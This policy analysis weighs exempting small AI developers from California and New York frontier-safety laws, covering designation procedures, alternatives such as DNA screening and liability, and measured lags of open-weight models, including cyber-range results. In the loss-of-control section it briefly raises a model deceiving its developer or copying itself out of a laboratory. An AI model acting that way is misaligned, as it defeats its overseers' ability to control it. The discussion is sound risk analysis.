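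A mistaken designation would also be expensive. If full compliance costs $2 million a year, as assumed earlier, a developer with $5 million in revenue would spend $1 million, a fifth of its revenue, during the six months it must wait under the European rules before asking for reassessment. Officials may still designate too many models, because the public will blame them for missing a disaster but probably won't notice that a start-up closed. If designations expired after a year, the regulator would at least have to justify renewing them.

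If the regulator can extend the law, lobbyists will shift their attention from the legislature to the agency. A leading company could urge the regulator to designate a cheaper rival, and the rival could offer officials jobs. A regulator is in some ways more vulnerable to this than a legislature, because fewer people make the decision and fewer reporters watch them. SB 1047's ban on financial interests would have addressed the most blatant conflicts, and the AI Act requires a published list of designated models, which lets outsiders look for suspicious patterns. Neither measure prevents companies from quietly pressing officials to leave a model off the list.

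### What makes a delegation valid

Under California's constitution, the Legislature must decide the fundamental policy but can let an agency work out how to apply it. The state supreme court explained in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968) that a delegation also needs safeguards against abuse. A statute that let an official cover "any AI developer when appropriate" would be vulnerable because it lacks both a clear policy and safeguards. A statute that named the danger, listed the evidence the official must consider and allowed appeals to a court would probably be upheld.

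The procedure depends on whether the agency changes a general rule or singles out one company. To change a threshold for everyone, a California agency must normally allow 45 days for public comment. A separate state office then checks that the statute authorizes the regulation and that the regulation is necessary. If the decision concerns one named developer, the due process guarantees of the state and federal constitutions usually require the agency to give that developer notice and a chance to respond.

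When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This requirement is easy to meet. The US Supreme Court has struck down delegations for lacking such a principle only twice, both times in 1935, and it rejected another challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Two other rules are more likely to limit a federal agency. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency has needed clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of vast economic and political importance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A federal bill should therefore explicitly grant the power to designate models and state its limits.

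If California used "catastrophic risk" as the test for designation, it would also have to widen SB 53's definition of the term. Otherwise, a developer could argue that its smaller model can never meet the test.

### Four compromises on one calendar

Legislators can let a regulator make some decisions about extending the law without giving it a free hand. Suppose a Californian regulator learns on October 1, 2027, that the small developer has finished its model, trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, that the model scores 62 on the virus test after fine-tuning, and that the developer will publish the parameters on December 1. The Legislature finished its regular business in September and doesn't return until January 3, 2028, after the planned release. Suppose also that the law requires covered developers to reduce serious risks before an open release. SB 53 has no such requirement, so extending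 it to this developer would mainly require the developer to produce documents.

If the regulator can only report to the legislature, it might do so on October 15. Legislators might then introduce a bill in January and pass it that summer, and the law would take effect on January 1, 2029, 13 months after the release. Even an urgent bill, which needs two-thirds of each house, would come too late unless the governor called a special session in the autumn.

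**A temporary order that lapses unless the legislature confirms it.** The regulator gives the developer two weeks to respond and issues an order on October 15, well before the release. If the order lasts 180 days, it lapses on April 12, 2028, unless the legislature confirms it. Similarly, British ministers can make urgent public health regulations that take effect at once and lapse unless both houses of Parliament approve them within 28 days, not counting long recesses. California already lets agencies adopt emergency regulations for 180 days, with up to two extensions of 90 days each. But an agency makes those regulations permanent by completing the ordinary procedure, without a vote in the Legislature.

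The 180 days would leave legislators 100 days after they return. That is enough time to pass a bill, but not for an ordinary bill to take effect, so a third of either house could end the order by refusing to support an urgent bill. Legislators could avoid this if the original law said that the order continues when both houses pass an ordinary confirming bill in time and the governor signs it. Otherwise the developer could publish the model on April 13.

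**The proposal could take effect unless legislators reject it.** The regulator submits it on October 15, but a fair deadline counts only days when the Legislature is in session. If legislators get 60 such days, counted from January 3 without a break, the developer's duties begin on March 3, 2028, three months after the release. California's governor can already reorganize state agencies through plans that take effect after 60 days unless either house objects. Congress used a similar method to close military bases. It had 45 days to reject each list of closures and never did.

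Giving one house a veto over a designation would be legally risky. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote of one house, and California courts have been wary of similar vetoes except in agency reorganizations. Legislators might therefore have to reject the proposal by statute, with the governor's signature. An ordinary rejection bill would not take effect until January 1, 2029, so the developer would be under its new duties for ten months.

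**A guaranteed-vote rule** would require both houses to vote on the regulator's proposal by March 3, 2028, so a committee chair couldn't keep it from reaching a vote. Congress has used such rules for trade agreements since 1974. The deadline would speed up the decision, but a statute passed by a simple majority still wouldn't take effect until January 2029, unless two-thirds of each house made it urgent. Each house could also waive the deadline, because it controls its own rules.

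The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, appears to require Congress's approval for any new definition of the advanced systems it covers. If Congress does not have to vote, such a requirement works much like California's July clause, because an agency can propose a wider law but Congress can ignore the proposal.

With **a power to demand information**, the regulator demands the developer's test results and release plans on October 1 and sets a deadline of October 22. It then has 40 days to check the results, ask the developer to wait, and warn the laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. The developer can still release the model on December 1. But the burden on the developer is small, and the regulator could use this power before it had any finding, to look for dangerous models among developers the law doesn't cover.

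| Design | When the developer's duties begin | What happens if legislators do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Report, then an ordinary bill | January 1, 2029 | The developer never has any duties |
| Temporary order | October 15, 2027 | The duties end on April 12, 2028 |
| Proposal that takes effect unless rejected | March 3, 2028 | The duties continue |
| Guaranteed vote | Spring 2028 with two-thirds of each house, otherwise January 1, 2029 | A house must first waive the rule; the developer then has no duties |
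| Demand for information | October 1, 2027, but only to answer | The regulator keeps the information and can do nothing more |

Only the temporary order would require this developer to reduce the risk before December 1, and it depends on the regulator already having good evidence in October. A law could combine the order with the power to demand information, and guarantee a vote so that legislators had to decide openly whether the order should lapse. The regulator would still need to know which developers to ask for information.

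## The case for acting on points other than the developer

An attacker who gets a chatbot's advice on making a virus still has to buy DNA and equipment and do difficult laboratory work. Governments could concentrate on those later steps, regardless of who trained the model. Start-up and open-source advocates like this approach because they fear that rules on developers will entrench the largest companies. Some researchers prefer it because they expect dangerous capabilities to spread anyway.

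### What start-ups and open-source developers fear

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI start-ups. In its *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, one of the firm's investors describes companies of about seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background. The investor argues that writing an impact report would slow them down badly, while Google or Meta could hand it to a legal department. According to MeriTalk, the industry coalition Chamber of Progress said the first RAISE bill would "effectively crown the existing tech giants" as winners.

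An exemption like SB 53's largely addresses this complaint. a16z itself prefers a revenue test to a compute test, although it worries about companies that grow very fast, such as one that reached $500 million in annualized revenue in about 15 months with few employees. These advocates would therefore largely accept the exemption and object to removing it.

The largest companies also seem unlikely to have wanted the stricter bills. Engine, which represents start-ups, signed R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, but so did the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta.

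Open-source developers have a better argument, because it applies even if the law exempts every small company. In a letter about the RAISE Act, the AI Alliance (2025) warned that leading developers might stop releasing open models if they had to anticipate and prevent every misuse. Start-ups would then lose the free models they build on. The bill then required safeguards against misuse, but the amended Act mostly requires disclosure, so the danger is now smaller. It would grow again if legislators imposed heavy duties on open releases.

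These advocates would rather regulate harmful uses. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, argue on behalf of a16z that responsibility should usually fall on the company that brings a product to customers, and never on an open-source developer for what others do with its model. That works for a faulty medical chatbot, because a company sold it, but it leaves no company to hold responsible when a terrorist runs a downloaded model at home.

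### Preparing for capabilities that spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) begins its argument with the falling cost of training AI models. It cites an estimate that OpenAI needed at least $4.6 million of computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A rule aimed at a fixed level of capability would therefore apply to more and smaller developers each year, and perhaps eventually to private individuals. Bernardi and colleagues consider this both impractical and undesirable.

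Their alternative is adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a capability while assuming it will spread. To protect a power grid, a government could make attacks harder or riskier, for example by detecting and prosecuting intruders. It could help grid operators fix flaws so that attacks fail. It could also limit the damage with backup power for hospitals and practiced plans for restarting the grid. Bernardi and colleagues call these avoidance, defense and remedy, and present them as a complement to rules on developers.

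Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of building the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. She says a policy against terrorist misuse has to deal with a fixed level of performance, such as the ability to guide a novice through making smallpox. She compares the falling cost to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

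She calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments should use it to build defenses such as vaccines, disease monitoring and better security for infrastructure. They can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and by encouraging developers to delay open releases.

This last point supports some rules for small developers, because the buffer ends as soon as anyone releases a sufficiently capable open model. If a Californian start-up would have released one in December and a foreign company in March, delaying the start-up gives everyone preparing defenses three more months. The delay gains almost nothing if the foreign company has already released its model.

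In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say the leading models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. They expect that a government trying to keep capabilities from spreading would need ever more intrusive powers. Their main precedent is automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed unaided humans for years and are free to download. These tools helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems than attackers did. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that early internet attacks did serious damage before defenses caught up, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. The precedent is also less reassuring for biology, because vaccines take much longer to distribute than software fixes, which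 a company can send out overnight.

### Foreign developers and copies beyond recall

Both groups point out that Americans can get strong models from abroad. Ramaswamy and Perault report that downloads of the Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, had passed 700 million on the hosting site Hugging Face by January 2026. They also cite a study by a16z and OpenRouter, which found that open Chinese models made up as much as 30% of AI use in some weeks of 2025. Developers use OpenRouter to switch between models, so its customers are probably not typical, but Chinese open models are clearly popular.

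California could do little to their developers. A California court might hear a case against a foreign company that sells to Californians, but the state would struggle to collect a fine if the company had no American assets, because foreign courts seldom enforce another government's penalties. Ramaswamy and Perault also suggest that state rules on out-of-state developers may be unconstitutional. That objection looks weaker after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court upheld California's standards for pork sold in the state, although they mostly affected farms in other states.

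The federal government has more power over foreign companies. Its Entity List restricts American exports to named organizations, and the Commerce Department added Zhipu AI, a Chinese open-weight developer, in January 2025. Some American companies have since accused Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models. As of October 2026, officials had not listed any open-weight company in response, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Listing a company could make its next model harder to build, but would not remove existing copies of its previous model.

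A hosted model is much easier to withdraw than one whose parameters have been published, because its developer can switch it off. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide.

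China's government could restrict future releases itself. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on advanced AI, with thresholds that include 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters and a ranking among the world's top ten models (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026). Interim rules already require exporters of the listed technologies to register (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). If the final rules keep these thresholds, China will have much the same gap as California, because a Chinese model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations would probably be exempt unless it ranked in the top ten.

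A state has more power over hosts and users within its borders. It can order a host with local staff and assets to remove a model, and it can prosecute anyone who uses a model to hack a hospital or build a weapon. But prosecution comes after the harm unless police catch the plot early, and a list of everyone who downloaded a popular model would hardly help them do that.

The supply of foreign models weakens the case for restricting American developers whose models merely match what is already available, but not the case for restricting a Californian developer that is about to publish a dangerous capability before anyone else.

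### Screening orders for DNA

A person who wants to build a virus from scratch usually needs to order pieces of DNA. Under a screening system, the supplier's software compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA, and can refuse the order. This works whichever AI model advised the customer, including a foreign one.

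In 2024, under President Biden's executive order on AI, the White House science office published a screening framework for anyone spending federal research money. President Trump told officials in May 2025 to revise or replace it, and his AI plan that July again relied on conditions on federal funding. Such conditions do not cover a private buyer who uses a supplier that doesn't screen. Legislators could instead require every supplier to screen, and a state could do so for suppliers that sell to its residents.

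Customers can also divide an order among several suppliers, so that none of them sees the whole sequence, or make short pieces on their own machines. Suppliers can counter the first method by sharing records of suspicious orders. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI models that design proteins could rewrite known toxins so that screening software often missed them, and that updated software caught most but not all of the rewritten versions. Screening therefore needs constant updating, and it does nothing about chemical weapons, cyberattacks or a pathogen that someone takes from a laboratory freezer.

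### Checks on customers who rent computing power

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made operators of large computing clusters check customers who used enough compute to train a model the bill covered. As passed by the Legislature, it would have required an operator to record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and internet addresses, and to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep its records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly. The maximum fine started at $50,000.

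These checks would have missed the small developer with the open-weight model described earlier. The bill defined a cluster as networked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 chips if each can perform 10^15. The small developer could train its model in about 87 days on 1,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. An operator with 20,000 such chips would have had no duties, and an operator with a large enough cluster would have had to check only customers using at least 33 times as much compute as the small developer.

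Legislators could lower the threshold to 10^24 operations, which 1,000 such chips would complete in 29 days. Operators would then have to check more customers with innocent purposes, and a developer could still divide its work between two companies. No practical threshold would be low enough to cover someone who spends $4,000 on extra biology training for a downloaded model, because that sum buys about a thousandth of the compute used to train the small developer's model, at the illustrative prices used earlier.

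Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act includes these checks, but the federal government has introduced a version for a different purpose. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes from using advanced chips in data centers elsewhere. Data centers, overseas chip factories and exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the rule's limit at roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

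That is far below SB 1047's cluster size, but the rule depends on the customer's nationality and ownership, so it isn't aimed at an American start-up renting 1,000 chips in Oregon. The House also passed a bill in January on foreign adversaries' access to American technology through cloud services. Legislators who wanted to identify American developers outside the frontier safety laws could borrow the method but would need a different trigger.

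### Duties on sites that host models

Most people get open-weight models from a few large websites. A law could require these sites to identify anyone who uploads a model trained with more than 10^24 operations, ask for the results of a standard danger test, and remove the model if a court orders it. The sites could ignore the many smaller models they carry.

These duties would slow the spread of a dangerous model, whether its main use was biological or cyber, but couldn't stop it. A developer could publish the model on its own site or a foreign one, and people who had already downloaded it could pass it on. Checking a model before publication is therefore much more useful than being able to remove it afterward. The check would also work on foreign models, as long as their developers wanted to reach the audience of an American site.

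The frontier laws in California and New York place no duties on hosts as such. Platforms already have a removal duty under the federal Take It Down Act, which since May 2026 has given them 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. But a host would probably challenge a state law on model weights under the First Amendment and under Section 230, the federal statute that generally protects websites from liability for what others post. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that court rulings helped end the government's restrictions on encryption software.

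Ramaswamy and Perault object to any law that requires developers to revoke a license. Open-source licenses are irrevocable, they argue, so such a law would effectively ban them. A removal order avoids this problem because it requires the host to stop distributing the model but leaves people who already have it with their legal rights to use it.

### Faster repair of software flaws

If a model helps attackers find flaws in software, defenders can use a similar model to find them sooner. They then have to write a fix, send it to everyone who uses the software and get it installed. AI has probably helped most with finding flaws and writing fixes, but a hospital that can't take its equipment offline may still wait months to install a fix.

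Governments can set deadlines for fixing and reporting software flaws. A 2021 directive made US federal civilian agencies repair flaws on an official list within a fixed time, but it did not bind hospitals, water companies or schools. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to start reporting flaws that attackers are already exploiting in September 2026, and most of its other duties begin in December 2027. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for testing in places that can't afford it, and to reward outsiders who report flaws in systems other than technology companies' products.

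Faster repair reduces damage from cyberattacks by criminals, foreign governments and runaway AI agents alike. It obviously gives no protection against a pathogen.

### Liability for harm

Legislators could exempt small developers from paperwork but make them pay damages if their models contribute to a disaster. Negligence law already applies to companies of any size. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has also barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system acted autonomously. California has sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking in the summer of 2026, as Johnson reported, and OpenAI is rich enough for the threat of damages to matter.

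Liability may not give a small developer enough reason to prevent harm. Suppose a company has $5 million in assets, and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 million, but the company can lose at most $5 million, so its expected loss is only $5,000. If money were its only motive, it would spend no more than $5,000 on removing the danger.

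SB 1047 would have let courts ignore corporate structures set up to avoid liability, and would have voided contracts that shifted liability onto users. Neither rule helps when the developer has no money. Compulsory insurance would help more. For the same model, a $100 million policy would cost at least $100,000 a year if that chance were annual, or 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 million a year. An insurer would want to test the model first, which is useful in itself, but might refuse to insure any open release.

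Victims would also have to prove that the model contributed to the harm, and an attacker who ran it offline may leave no record of its output. Many open-source advocates want to exempt developers of open models from all liability for misuse, which would leave victims with a claim only against the attacker. European legislators have taken a middle course with new product liability rules, which cover software but exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The rules apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

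### Free testing and shared tools

Many small developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities if it were cheap. A government laboratory could run the tests for free, or lend developers its test questions, computing power and software for blocking harmful requests.

Britain's AI Security Institute already gives away its evaluation software, and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models, including DeepSeek's in 2025. Ramaswamy and Perault propose a national institute that would provide start-ups with affordable computing and evaluation tools. They also point to CalCompute, a public computing system for which California is developing a framework, and to a similar cluster in New York. The start-up lobby and safety advocates can both support this kind of public help, which is rare in this debate.

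Voluntary testing attracts careful developers, but careless ones may not take part. A developer that learns its model is dangerous can still publish it. Legislators could encourage testing by letting developers cite it in a lawsuit as evidence of reasonable care.

### Loss of control, and what an exemption allows

The table compares how well each measure would work against the main dangers and what it would require of a developer exempt from the frontier law.

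| Measure | Biological attack | Cyberattack | Loss of control inside an uncovered laboratory | Burden on the exempt developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Strong, with gaps | None | None | None |
| Compute-customer checks | Indirect | Indirect | Some, if the laboratory rents its chips | Small |
| Duties on hosts | Delays open models | Delays open models | None | Some, for open releases |
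| Faster software repair | None | Strong where users install fixes | Makes it harder for an escaped model to break into other systems | None |
| Liability | Weak if the developer is poor | Weak if the developer is poor | Weak if the developer is poor | Possibly large |
| Free testing | Some | Some | Some, if the laboratory asks for it early | None |

Loss of control is the most serious omission. A model could deceive its developer or copy itself out of the laboratory without involving any DNA supplier or host of open models. Toner says her argument doesn't cover such risks, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none with machines smarter than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues do discuss loss of control, but mainly as a gradual handover of important decisions to AI. Their remedies, such as requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions, would not reveal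 what was happening inside a small company.

SB 1047's shutdown requirement for computing clusters might have helped, but only if someone noticed the problem and the laboratory didn't own its chips. The hypothetical laboratory with $3 billion from investors could buy its own. For such a laboratory, nothing else is a good substitute for duties on the developer. At a minimum, legislators could protect any AI developer's employees who report a catastrophic danger. General whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and an exempt laboratory may not be breaking any law.

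Adaptation also needs money and time. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that American governments have underinvested in resilience. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun. How long it lasts depends on how quickly followers catch up, but a plan that relies on new vaccines and rebuilt hospital networks needs years. Toner doubts the buffer would be enough if AI advanced very fast and several threats arrived at once.

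Exempting small developers makes these defenses more necessary, and most of them are compatible with the exemption. Legislators can fund screening, software repair and free testing without adding duties for exempt companies. Duties on hosts and compulsory insurance would bring back some of the costs that the exemption spares small developers, so legislators would need to limit them to fairly capable models. Free testing could also supply evidence for a regulator's report on uncovered developers, if the testing agreement lets the laboratory share dangerous results with whoever writes the report.

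## How much danger a developer behind the frontier adds

In 2026, the best open-weight models could do roughly what the best closed models had done four to seven months earlier. Both sides of the exemption debate can cite that figure, because followers are behind, but only by months. How much danger a follower adds depends on what its model is compared with and on whether people can prepare before it catches up.

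### Absolute capability and marginal risk

One way to judge a model is by its absolute capability, meaning what it lets someone do. That capability doesn't shrink when other developers move ahead. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen in 2026 can still do so in 2028, even if it looks primitive by then.

The other way is by marginal risk, which counts only what the model adds to existing models and other tools. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding with only a search engine, a 3% chance with the best open-weight model already available, and a 3.5% chance with a new open-weight model. The new model adds 0.5 percentage points compared with the existing model, but 2.5 compared with the search engine. Anyone who calls a model's marginal risk small should therefore say what they compared it with.

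OpenAI reasoned this way when it released two open-weight models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as good at biology as possible, then compared it with other developers' open-weight models. Because another model already scored at or near the same level, OpenAI concluded that its release might add a little biological risk but would not significantly advance the frontier.

This reasoning can be sound for a single release but fail for a series. If ten releases each raise the attacker's chance of success by half a percentage point, every developer can truthfully say it added little, but together the releases raise the chance from 3% to 8%.

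A weaker open-weight model can also add danger even when a better closed model exists, because the company that hosts the closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban customers. The best model an attacker can use unobserved may therefore come from a developer behind the frontier.

The risk of accidents has to be calculated differently, because one laboratory's accident doesn't replace another's. If ten laboratories each had an independent 1% chance a year of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance of at least one such accident would be 9.6%. An eleventh laboratory with the same chance would add another 0.9 points, however far ahead the other ten were. A follower's weaker model would probably do less damage if it escaped, so there is reason to assume that followers are less likely to cause a catastrophe, but nobody has measured these chances.

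### Why leaders might give enough warning

Supporters of the exemption assume that leaders reach each dangerous capability first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model. A developer spends an amount of money, i, on training. Chip prices determine how much compute the money buys, f_h(i), and training methods determine how good a model the compute produces:

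performance = f_a(f_h(i))

As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also produces a better model, which they call the performance effect. Followers catch up with last year's models while leaders move on to new ones.

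If a dangerous capability appears at a certain level of performance, the biggest spenders reach it first, then companies with moderate budgets, then individuals. Regulators who watch the leaders can therefore see each danger early, and the leaders can use their better models to build defenses. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the leaders helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time."

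A leading developer's head start may not reduce the danger from developers behind it. A leader that doesn't test its model rigorously may not notice a dangerous capability until the model is widely available. A leader that publishes its model's parameters gives everyone the capability at once, so there is no lag. Having a better model may not help defenders much either, especially in biology, where even a very good protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse one.

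A warning helps only if defenders have enough time to act on it. The model doesn't estimate that time, so researchers have to measure it.

### Measurements of the lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measured the general lag of open-weight models behind closed ones in May 2026, using an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The gap averaged four months. The average was six months when they required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's. They had previously found an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

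Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their most capable models, so the comparison leaves some of those models out.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports results that fit the first reason. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June. On a public software benchmark, the model scored 75%, 14 points below Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a private benchmark, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, got almost the same scores as GLM-5.2 on both. The public mathematics tests were too easy to show any gap, since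 all three models scored at least 95%.

Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months before GLM-5.2. In hacking, it found GLM-5.2 similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out about four months before GLM-5.2.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually take ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models released four months before it at all four levels of difficulty, and V4 Pro performed like a closed model released five months before it. On a longer simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it, while V4 Pro did worse than a model of the same age that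 had not been among the leaders. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap appeared to be narrowing.

AISI warns against generalizing from this result. It tested only cyber capabilities, and the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

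By August, Z.ai had a stronger model, GLM-5.3. In the company's own tests, it beat leading American models at finding known flaws and trailed only two of the tested models at exploiting them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, an outside estimate in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* was lower, placing GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Counted from the model's announcement, that lag puts it at the frontier of early 2026, before the April jumps.

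Two other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a commercial index of general ability and matches GLM-5.2 with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, while the best closed model at that time scored 60. The lag in months can be short even when the leaders are well ahead in ability, if they have just made a big advance.

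| Source | Date | What the tests covered | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | Best open-weight model each day | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
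| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs | Open-weight models | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

All of these measurements track the best open-weight developers, which are not typical small firms. Z.ai was worth about $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI, although its 2025 revenue was $105 million. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022 and, if that continues, will pass $500 million in 2028. So even if Z.ai trained a model above California's compute threshold, it would not have the heavier duties until 2029.

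A start-up that trained a model from scratch for a few million dollars would probably be much further behind the leaders than Z.ai is. But it can instead download the best open-weight model and train it further, which means it starts only a few months behind.

### An open-weight model on AISI's network range

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and involves about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

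Kimi K3, an open-weight model made by Moonshot AI in Beijing, has since finished it too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. Moonshot made K3 available on July 16, about three months after Mythos Preview appeared, and later released its weights, as TechInformed confirms.

Three months is shorter than any lag in the table, but K3 had not really matched the leaders. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The two most reliable closed models finished six and seven of their ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in browser software, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

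*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private evaluator Irregular, found K3 substantially more reliable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models. Irregular concluded that open-weight models were advancing quickly along the path closed models had taken.

K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

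Repeated hacking attempts are cheap. In 2026 Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, tested several on two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying a report by WIRED, says that an attempt cost $2 to $3 with a DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with a restricted OpenAI model. The DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives and the OpenAI model about 81%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, which required breaking into one company to reach another. There the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model met 27.

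But every failed attempt on a real network could alert its owner. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and UK AISI built in a path for the attacker to find. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gives it initial access.

It is less clear whether K3 is above the compute threshold in California's law. Epoch AI estimated that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about a seventeenth of the threshold. K3 may have taken considerably more.

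Meanwhile, the leading models have succeeded against harder targets. In December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a better protected simulated network with no planted attack path, in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of success with GPT-6.2 Astra as $168. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended.

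GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open-weight developers stay six to seven months behind, one of their models will reach its level in about March or April 2027. That estimate is based on a short record, and another jump by the leading developers could lengthen the lag.

### When the lag is long enough

Suppose defenders need A months to prepare for a capability, and followers take L months to reach it. If A is larger than L, people are exposed for A − L months. Otherwise they are not exposed.

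| Preparation time | Exposure if the lag is 4 months | Exposure if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0 |
| 24 months | 20 months | 17 months |

A large software company might be able to repair a set of flaws in three months. Hospitals replacing old equipment, or scientists developing a new vaccine, could easily need 24 months or more. The current lag is therefore long enough for fast defenses but far too short for slow ones, and it hardly matters whether the lag is four months or seven. These preparation times are assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

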